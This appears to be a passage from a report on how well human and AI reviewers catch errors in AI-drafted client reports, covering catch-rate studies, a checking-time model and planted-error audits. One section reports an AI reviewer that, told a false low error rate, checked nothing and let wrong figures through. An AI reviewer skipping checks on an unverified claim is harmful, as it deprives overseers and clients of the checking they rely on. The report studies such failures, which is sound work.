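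The last condition is that the reviewer has the authority to stop delivery. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which blocks the next step. That monograph is about software, but the distinction also applies in an office. If Dvořák marks a claim "not supported" and Lind can still email the PDF to the client, the review is advisory. To make it a gate, the firm could keep the final file in a folder that only Brady can release it from, and have the system block release while any row is open.

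Dvořák needs the power to hold back a claim, but not to cancel the whole report. Only Brady should be able to overrule him, in writing and with a reason. Brady must be able to delay the report even if another partner owns the client relationship.

When one of these conditions is missing, the reviewer should say which one in the table instead of giving a verdict. An entry such as "Not checked, no access to the interview notes" gives Brady something to act on before Thursday.

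## How many errors human reviewers catch

Even if Dvořák and Osei have the skills, time, files and authority to stop delivery, they will still miss some errors. In the calculation for second reviewers, we assumed that one person catches 40% of errors. Measured catch rates range from about 20% to over 90%, and much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewer can check the text against.

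### Planted errors in journal papers

For decades, medical journals have measured how many errors their peer reviewers catch. In the 1990s, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 262 of its reviewers an invented manuscript about a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors planted in it. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. Those who recommended rejecting the manuscript found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended accepting it found 17%.

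The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a similar test using one paper with eight weaknesses, and 221 reviewers commented on an average of two. Some reviewers were required to sign their reports, but this made no difference to how many weaknesses they found. This is evidence against the idea that putting people's names in a table of claims makes them more careful, although signing for one sentence is a more specific commitment than signing a whole review.

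The largest trial also comes from the BMJ. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers the same three papers over time, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%.

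The averages hide large differences between people. On the first paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, it would have been only

$$\sqrt{9 \times 0.287 \times 0.713} \approx 1.36.$$

A reviewer who found one error was more likely than average to find another, so the result depended a good deal on who reviewed the paper. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that patients hadn't been allocated to treatments fairly. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about a study's context as ones that editors shouldn't expect reviewers to find. In a market report, such an error might be a forecast that doesn't account for what earlier forecasts got wrong.

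Training helped reviewers catch slightly more errors. The BMJ gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-study package, and both groups found more major errors than the control group. The benefit had disappeared six months later, according to ReimagineReview, a directory of peer-review projects. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled ten studies and concluded that training "may slightly improve" error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

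Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, because researchers choose them. The little evidence on natural errors shows reviewers doing no better. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

None of these results includes a usable false-alarm rate, and they aren't a fair measure of what careful people can do. Journal reviewers are mostly volunteers who have only the manuscript, and the BMJ's spent just under two hours on a paper. They judge whether a paper deserves publication, and one fatal flaw may be enough to decide that. But a subject expert who reads a 200-page market report for two hours the day before delivery is in much the same position.

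### Experts checking an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both the errors reviewers caught in AI output and their false alarms. The paper's AI judge, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten such points without help. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

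Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. They discarded eight of these because the videos didn't clearly prove them wrong, which left 26. The experts were warned that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but didn't know that anyone had planted errors.

Reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They were also somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

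At these rates, a larger share of a reviewer's objections will be mistaken when errors are less common than in the test, where about a quarter of the scores in the comparison were wrong. If 5 of 100 claims are wrong, for example, the reviewer will object to about 12 claims and be right about 2 of them. A colleague who has to answer all 12 objections may soon stop taking them seriously.

Dong and colleagues also report that experts often recognised a bad AI score without revising their own. The experts gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, then changed them in 21% of the judgements on planted errors and 17% of those on correct scores. Keeping the original score could be the right response to a planted error. For example, an expert who had given a 4 and disagreed with the AI's 1 was right to keep the 4. In about 11 of the 312 judgements on planted errors (17% of the revisions), the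 expert moved towards the wrong score.

In a consultancy the default is the opposite, because the agent's sentence goes to the client unless someone changes it. If a reviewer notices a problem but decides it's probably fine, the error reaches the client. EduPanel doesn't measure how often this would happen.

In other ways, the test made the reviewers' task somewhat easier, because they had watched the video and formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. But judging teaching quality leaves more room for opinion than checking a growth rate, and the experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately.

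The AI system, EduPanel, also flagged an error that all 12 human experts missed. A biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. Adding more reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge wouldn't have helped.

### Doctors with wrong AI drafts and advice

The test closest to review before delivery involved messages to patients. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, and recorded what the doctors changed before "sending" them, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Depending on the error, 5 to 7 of the 20 doctors (25% to 35%) addressed it adequately. epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45%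 of the faulty drafts unchanged and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

This simulation had no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors the same doctors would have made writing the replies themselves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and found that almost every one needed editing before they could send it. But many edits concern tone or length, and a doctor can shorten a message and leave a wrong dose in it, so a record that someone edited a draft is poor evidence that they checked it.

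Wrong advice can also lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

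| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* notes that experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Correct suggestions raised the radiologists' results in the left-hand column above what they achieve alone, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The AI was also simulated, and nearly a third of its suggestions after the first ten were wrong, an error rate that a hospital would be unlikely to accept in a real product.

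A randomised trial from 2025 gives a smaller but firmer estimate. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores by about 23 points on each. Every participant had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, but the training didn't stop the errors from lowering scores.

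*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below what participants achieved without AI. It also states that correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to odds rather than probability, unless participants were right less than 10% of the time without help.

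Most of this evidence is about doctors, and a diagnosis differs from a market report. Lawyers and accountants usually have more time than doctors to look things up, and they often rely on documents that a colleague can also open.

### Consultants on a task that defeated the model

The best-known experiment with consultants is in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. It involved 758 people from Boston Consulting Group, though it didn't test how they review a finished draft. Some of them were given a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Those participants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to settle the question, but details in the notes pointed to a different answer.

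Without AI, about 84% of consultants chose the right brand. Those using GPT-4 worked faster but were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Of the two groups with GPT-4, the one given a short introduction to using it well did worse (60% correct, against 70%). Graders rated the recommendations written with AI more highly, even when those recommendations were wrong. A partner who judges a draft by how well it reads would have been misled in the same way.

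The 19-point difference comes from a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, so it isn't the average effect of AI on consultants. On a separate set of tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants with AI were faster and did better work. The model dates from 2023, and a current agent would probably read the interview notes properly. The consultants also couldn't tell which kind of task they had been given, and that problem may well persist.

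### What "human plus AI" is compared with

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The meta-analysis makes two comparisons, so it gives some support both to the claim that adding a person makes AI worse and to the claim that adding AI makes people better. People often cite it as proof of one or the other.

It measures differences with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever did better in each experiment, people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.23$).

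The firm has a third question, whether an agent's draft improves when a person reviews it. The meta-analysis answers this only partly. When AI alone did better than people alone, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled good output or failed to correct bad output. When people did better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. If these findings apply to the firm's reviews, Osei's time is better spent reviewing the market definition than checking the agent's multiplication.

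The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision, such as whether a review is fake. Results were better on tasks that involved creating something, but these tasks made up a small part of the evidence. Hardly any of the 106 experiments can have involved an agent that writes long reports, since such agents barely existed before mid-2023.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes later trials with more encouraging results. One found a modest improvement when doctors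 received information in stages, and others suggest larger gains when people get training or when the workflow makes them work through the case with the AI.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

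People who rarely find anything seem to miss more because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Both habits are reasonable ways to save effort, so telling people to concentrate doesn't fix the problem. Experts have the same problem. When Evans and colleagues added mammograms with cancer to a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. They missed about 12% when the same images appeared in a test where half showed cancer.

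Fewer errors still reach the client as an agent improves, but more than a firm would predict from a catch rate measured on an older, worse agent. In a thousand of Wolfe's images, people would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools were most common and 3 of 10 when they were rarest. If their catch rate had stayed the same, they would have missed fewer than one of those 10.

Errors were also common in most of the tests above. They appeared in 22% of the drafts shown to Biro's doctors and 30% of the later suggestions shown to Dratsch's radiologists. If a new agent gets 2% of its claims wrong, a reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than reviewers did in these studies.

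Automated checks change how often reviewers find errors, because they sort the claims before anyone reads them. In the earlier example, 12 of the 17 claims that the software flagged were unsupported. A reviewer checking those will find an error more often than not, and will probably stay alert. Only 2 of the 43 claims that the software released were unsupported, so a reviewer who samples those will go a long time without finding an error. The circuit-board inspectors who worked after a robot had the same problem.

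It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to checking text. A reviewer who compares one sentence with one passage makes a separate decision each time, and can't stop searching halfway as easily as someone examining a picture. The reviewer may still come to expect the answer to be "supported".

### Invented references that passed peer review

A growing share of biomedical papers reach publication with references to works that don't exist. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and published the results as a letter in The Lancet, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. Two years later it was one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one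 in 277.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Most of those papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 article on a surgical technique, 60% of the 30 references the team could check were invented. The fake ones suited the article's narrow subject and carried the names of real urologists, but searching for a few of the titles would have exposed the problem.

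(CIDRAP also gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. Raconteur turned this into 56.9 of every 10,000 papers containing invented references. But one in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so the higher figure must count the references, not the papers. It is another misattributed figure from the outlet that misreported Deloitte's refund.)

These references got past authors, editors and reviewers, so review lets some through. The audit can't show what share reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many invented references they caught in papers that were corrected or rejected. Practical Neurology lists further limits. The audit covers only open-access papers and references with a PubMed identifier, and the team estimated how often its flags were right (91%) but not how many fakes it missed. The team also couldn't determine the cause, which might be AI tools, deliberate fraud or companies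 that sell fake papers.

Invented references are also much rarer here than in an agent's draft, at about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references. A reviewer who looked up ten references in every paper would find a fake roughly once in 2,400 papers, and would stop checking long before then. Most of the fakes that reviewers miss here are probably in references they never looked up.

Raconteur also mentions a study that found that 2% of citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network were hallucinated. Papers there go online without peer review, but comparing the two figures can't show whether that explains the difference, because the studies also differ in their subjects, methods and definitions of a fake citation.

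### Where review removed most of the errors

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from real hospital documents. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it.

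| | After the software | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note. The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the significant ones. The doctors then removed 29% of the remaining errors and about half of the remaining significant ones. These are net figures, since reviewers can also add mistakes. They are probably also a little too high, because the people who marked the errors missed some. When two of them marked the same sample of notes, they found 329 errors in total, but only 171 were found by both.

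Transcriptionists review under nearly ideal conditions. They check text all day, can compare every sentence with a recording, and in 2016 encountered an error about every 14 words. The doctors knew the patient and the subject, but they were reading a nearly clean text, often a day after dictating it and probably without replaying the recording. Their lower catch rate fits the low-prevalence effect, although it may also be because the easy errors were already gone. They still caught a larger share of the errors that mattered than of the rest.

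The errors that survived both reviews were often omissions. Omitted words made up 35% of the errors in the software's text and 41% of those in the signed notes. In one case a doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", which left an instruction that still read normally, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the words back. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, likewise observes that, with newer systems, reviewers can correct what is on the page more easily than they can notice what is missing.

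Reviewers can find omissions if they have the source beside them. At the Immune Epitope Database, a public collection of research data about immune responses, curators enter findings from published papers and a colleague reviews the entries. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* covers 97 papers reviewed this way. Reviewers raised 192 non-trivial issues across 72 of them, including 102 mistakes and 74 cases of data the curator had left out. The article doesn't measure what the reviewers missed, so it gives no catch rate. Still, they found many omissions, whereas the AI reviewers of psychology papers, which had only the paper itself, all missed the same seven omissions.

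### What transfers to client work

| Task and reviewers | Errors present | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 journal reviewers, one invented paper | 10 major, planted | About a third | No figure |
| 418 to 522 BMJ reviewers per paper, three papers | 9 major per paper, planted | 29% to 33% | No figure |
| 12 experts, an AI's scores for videos | 26 planted | 44% | 10% |
| 20 doctors, AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 drafts | 25% to 35% | No figure |
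| 27 radiologists, simulated AI suggestions | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20% to 46% | 18% to 20% |
| Transcriptionists, dictated notes with the recording | 8,161 natural | 94% (net) | No figure |
| Doctors, the same notes after correction | 461 natural | 29% (net) | No figure |

(For the radiologists, "caught" means that they gave the right rating despite a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm is a wrong rating despite a right one.)

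None of these studies took place at a consultancy, law firm or accounting firm preparing a document for a client. The reviews of hospital notes come closest, because professionals did them as part of their ordinary work and other people relied on the notes. Firms have drafts from before and after review that would show how many errors their reviewers catch, but they have little reason to publish the numbers.

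The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a market report, because researchers chose most of the errors, the AI systems were mostly older or simulated, and hardly any reviewer had anything to lose. A partner who could be sued may read more carefully than a volunteer, though no study here tested that.

The difference between reading a draft and comparing it with its sources probably matters here too. People who read a whole document looking for anything wrong find about a third of the serious errors, and machine-learning researchers with an hour and an audit agent found only a tenth. People who compare each sentence with its source can do far better. Osei reviews the whole draft by reading it, so the firm should assume that he will miss most of the errors only he could catch. The list of exclusions he receives should help, because it gives him something to compare the draft with.

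Dvořák's work is closer to the transcriptionists', but harder, because deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgement than matching words to a recording. His catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between EduPanel's 44% and the transcriptionists' 94%. In the market report, the software flagged 12 unsupported claims and released 2. If Dvořák recognises 94% of the flagged ones, about 3 unsupported claims reach the client. If he recognises 44%, about 9 do, and his table of claims looks equally complete in both cases.

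## How much to check, and how to measure what gets through

The firm has to measure its own review to find out whether Dvořák lets three unsupported claims through or nine. It also needs some idea of what an error costs before it can decide how long he should spend on a draft.

### A model of checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for something that may not be there. Lijo is an independent researcher who also works on AI software, and the mathematics comes from naval search theory of the 1940s. An agent delivers a draft, and a reviewer looks for an error in it. The model has five quantities:

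- $q$, the chance that the draft contains an error
- $V$, the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking
- $\kappa$, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there (unrelated to Cohen's kappa)
- $R$, the minutes it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds
- $c$, the minutes it takes to deal with an error that reaches the client, whoever has to spend them

If there is an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

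$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. After $V$ minutes, one more minute finds an error with a probability of about $(q/\kappa)\,e^{-V/\kappa}$, and finding it saves $c - R$ minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving equals the minute it takes:

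$$\frac{q}{\kappa}\, e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c - R) = 1.$$

Solving this for $V$ gives the best checking time,

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad \text{where} \quad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

If $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves.

The result assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that the search follows the curve above, and that a repaired draft is sound. It also assumes that the reviewer minimises everyone's expected total time, given the error rate they believe applies, and that they set a checking time in advance and don't stop early when they find an error.

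Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and letting one reach the client is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Then $q^\dagger$ is $5/590$, or about 0.85%. If the agent gets 10% of drafts wrong, a reviewer who knows this checks for 12.3 minutes and lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% checks for 0.8 minutes and lets one through in 8.5%.

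The second reviewer loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft. They look more productive because they spend about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors take up 46 minutes per draft later on. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, believing that every draft has an error, checks for 24 minutes and loses only 7 minutes more than the first reviewer.

### Why a better agent saves time before it improves quality

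With the same costs, a reviewer who always knows the agent's true error rate gets these results:

| Agent's error rate | Checking time (minutes) | Drafts that reach the client with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

As the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer checks less, and the client gets no fewer errors. The reviewer stops checking only when the error rate falls below 0.85%, and further improvements to the agent then reduce the number of errors the client gets.

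If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and the firm still checked for 12.3 minutes, it would let through fewer than one error in a thousand drafts. In the model, though, the extra checking would cost more than it saved.

Faster checking improves quality straight away. If showing the exact passage cuts $\kappa$ from 5 minutes to 1, $q^\dagger$ falls to 0.17%. For a draft from the agent with the 10% error rate, the reviewer then needs 4.1 minutes instead of 12.3 and lets through a fifth as many errors. At these error rates, a firm that wants cleaner reports should therefore improve the review page before it pays for a better agent. Lijo predicts this but hasn't tested it.

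### Where the model breaks

A market report with 100 claims and figures usually has several errors, so the model fits a single claim better than the whole document. Even for a single claim, it doesn't account for the way errors cluster.

The search curve also implies that a reviewer who looks long enough finds every error. Suppose instead that Dvořák can recognise only 60% of errors, because the rest need Osei's knowledge of the industry. By the same calculation, at an error rate of 10% he still lets through 4.8% with his best effort, and he could never have found nearly all of these. A better agent then does improve quality, because it makes fewer of the errors he can't see.

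Lijo also tried differently shaped search curves. The formula for the best checking time no longer held, but too much trust still never made the work slower or better. In another version, the reviewer stops at the first error. The share of bad drafts that get through then falls slightly, from 0.84% to 0.60%, as the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 30%.

The hardest number to obtain is $c$, and the firm may count only its own share. If it counts just the hour it would spend on an apology and a corrected file, $c$ is 60 minutes and $q^\dagger$ is 10%. The firm would then deliver drafts with a 10% error rate without checking them, while the client bears most of the harm. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the reviewer knows $q$.

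### AI reviewers with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures about three companies, such as revenue and operating margin. Some drafts had one planted error, and the rest had none. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines in the companies' official filings one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

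When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. At an error rate of 2% it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything.

Lijo then planted errors in 30% of drafts and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through on the same drafts. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later.

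Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it hadn't become more lenient about the evidence it saw. A warning to treat claims about the agent's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

The test provides no direct evidence about people. It covers one model that had its costs written into its instructions, and 12 of the 40 drafts contained an error. But it matters for a firm that uses an AI reviewer, because someone may well paste a vendor's claim of "97% accurate" into the reviewer's instructions. The firm should either give the reviewer an error rate that the firm has measured on the same kind of task or leave the rate out.

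### The limit set by reviewers' time

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, estimate how much time an expert saves by reviewing an AI draft instead of doing the work from scratch. On 220 tasks from 44 occupations, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to an expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes every draft that isn't better, the average time per task is

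$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises this to 1.39. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models produce acceptable drafts more often. But as Lijo points out, the speedup couldn't exceed 3.6 even if every draft were acceptable, because the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task. Raising that limit would require faster review.

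The 109 minutes may not be typical of review before delivery. The graders compared drafts with an expert's version, which takes extra reading, but they may not have traced each figure to its source. Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that review catches every unsatisfactory draft, and they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

One way to account for errors is to divide the time saved by the number of extra errors. In the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to it took 26.2 minutes on the task the model did poorly, 11.5 minutes less than the 37.7 taken by those without AI. But their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Lijo calculates that using AI saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong recommendation in less than $11.5/0.245$, or about 47 minutes, and few clients could undo a bad investment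 that quickly.

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their reviewers can handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It tracked pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

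| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. But there was apparently a limit to how many pull requests they commented on, and it didn't rise with the workload.

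The decline seems to come from volume, since reviewers didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from that review to approval.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals miss many defects, and they studied a single company with unusually large AI budgets. A consultancy would have even less warning of errors, because automated tests and daily use expose bad code, whereas a wrong growth rate can go unnoticed in a client's business plan for years.

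*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider study of public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, also finds that human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. The share of AI-written pull requests with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

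AI reviewers don't remove the bottleneck either, according to a survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). One reason may be that 89% of respondents check whether the AI's comments are valid, which is itself review work.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A firm can't easily measure its catch rate from natural errors, because it doesn't know how many there were. The errors may also be too rare to give a reliable estimate. Jarmak gives the example of a thousand items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

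So the firm plants errors. Suppose someone plants 20 across several reports and Dvořák finds 8. His catch rate is 40%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If he also found 8 natural errors in those reports, a 40% catch rate implies that there were 20 and 12 remain. About 34 would remain if his catch rate were 19%, and about 4 if it were 64%.

If review catches 40 of 100 planted errors, the interval for the catch rate narrows to about 30% to 50%. Planting 100 errors takes 20 reports at five per report. To show reliably that a new review page has raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the firm needs nearly 100 planted errors before the change and as many after it. Small firms will have to combine results from several reviewers, which hides the differences between reviewers.

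Airports have for years tested X-ray screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. It places images of weapons on the screen during ordinary work and records whether the screener spots them, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report to the US Congress. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Because real weapons are rare, the images are also meant to keep screeners in practice. Airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of the images.

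The images sometimes look unrealistic, for example because of visible artifacts, and a screener could learn to spot the artifacts instead of the weapons. Reviewers could likewise learn to spot clumsy planted errors instead of real ones. The firm should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes it has found in earlier drafts, such as a 2024 market share reported as the 2025 figure, or a passage about road freight cited to support a claim about all freight. It should also delete some caveats, because reviewers often miss omissions.

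GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that software problems had left gaps in airports' results from the system. It later found, in *Aviation Security*, that covert tests run by a separate inspection office gave sound results, but it doubted the quality of tests that officials ran at their own airports. At the consultancy, Lind therefore shouldn't choose or score the planted errors in a report that Lind has promised by Thursday.

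Planted errors must never reach the client. The safest method is to put them only in a review copy and apply Dvořák's corrections to a file that never contained them. He should know that the firm plants errors, but not where. After he submits his verdicts, the software can show him the planted errors he missed.

The measured catch rate will probably be a little too high, because planting makes errors more common and people find common errors more easily. It also covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If everyone at the firm assumes that "cold chain" means transport, nobody will plant an error about warehousing, so the firm won't learn that Dvořák would have missed it.

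### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A second method estimates the number of errors in a draft without planting any. Two people check the draft separately, and the firm counts the errors that both found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in the next catch.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 10 are half the total:

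$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together they found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different errors, so about 4 remain. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 16 to about 25, so between zero and about nine errors could remain.

The formula only works if the two reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose there are 20 errors and the reviewers find 12 and 10 again, but their misses have a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier examples. They would then both find about 8 of the same errors instead of 6, and the formula would give a total of 15. Together they would have found 14, so the firm would expect one error to remain when six do.

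Errors that neither reviewer can see distort the estimate even more. If the draft also contained ten of them, none of the three counts would change and the estimate would still be 20. So it is best to treat the estimate as a minimum, and a result of "none left" as weak evidence that no errors remain.

The estimate can also be too high. Dvořák and Osei look for different things, so they will find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them. The method needs two people looking for the same things, and the firm has to remove false alarms before counting.

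### How many clean drafts justify no checking

In the worked example, checking stops paying when fewer than 0.85% of drafts have an error. To show that an agent is that good, someone has to audit its drafts. If the error rate were exactly $q$, the chance that $k$ independent drafts are all clean would be $(1-q)^k$. For $q = 0.85\%$, this falls to 5% at

$$k = \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1 - 0.0085)} \approx 352.$$

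So the firm needs 352 audited drafts without a single error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. If one of them has an error, it needs about 560. (A quick approximation for the first figure is three divided by the target rate.)

At one report a week, 352 reports take almost seven years, and the firm would have to start counting again each time the vendor replaced the model. Few consultancies will be able to justify skipping review of whole reports this way. A firm can realistically check enough single claims of one kind, although claims from the same report aren't fully independent.

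A clean audit only means that the auditor found no errors. If auditors catch 40% of errors, most bad drafts look clean, and 352 clean results only show that the error rate is below about 2.1%. Showing that it is below 0.85% would take about 880 clean results. The firm therefore has to measure its auditors' catch rate before it can interpret their clean audits.

### A sampling plan for the market report

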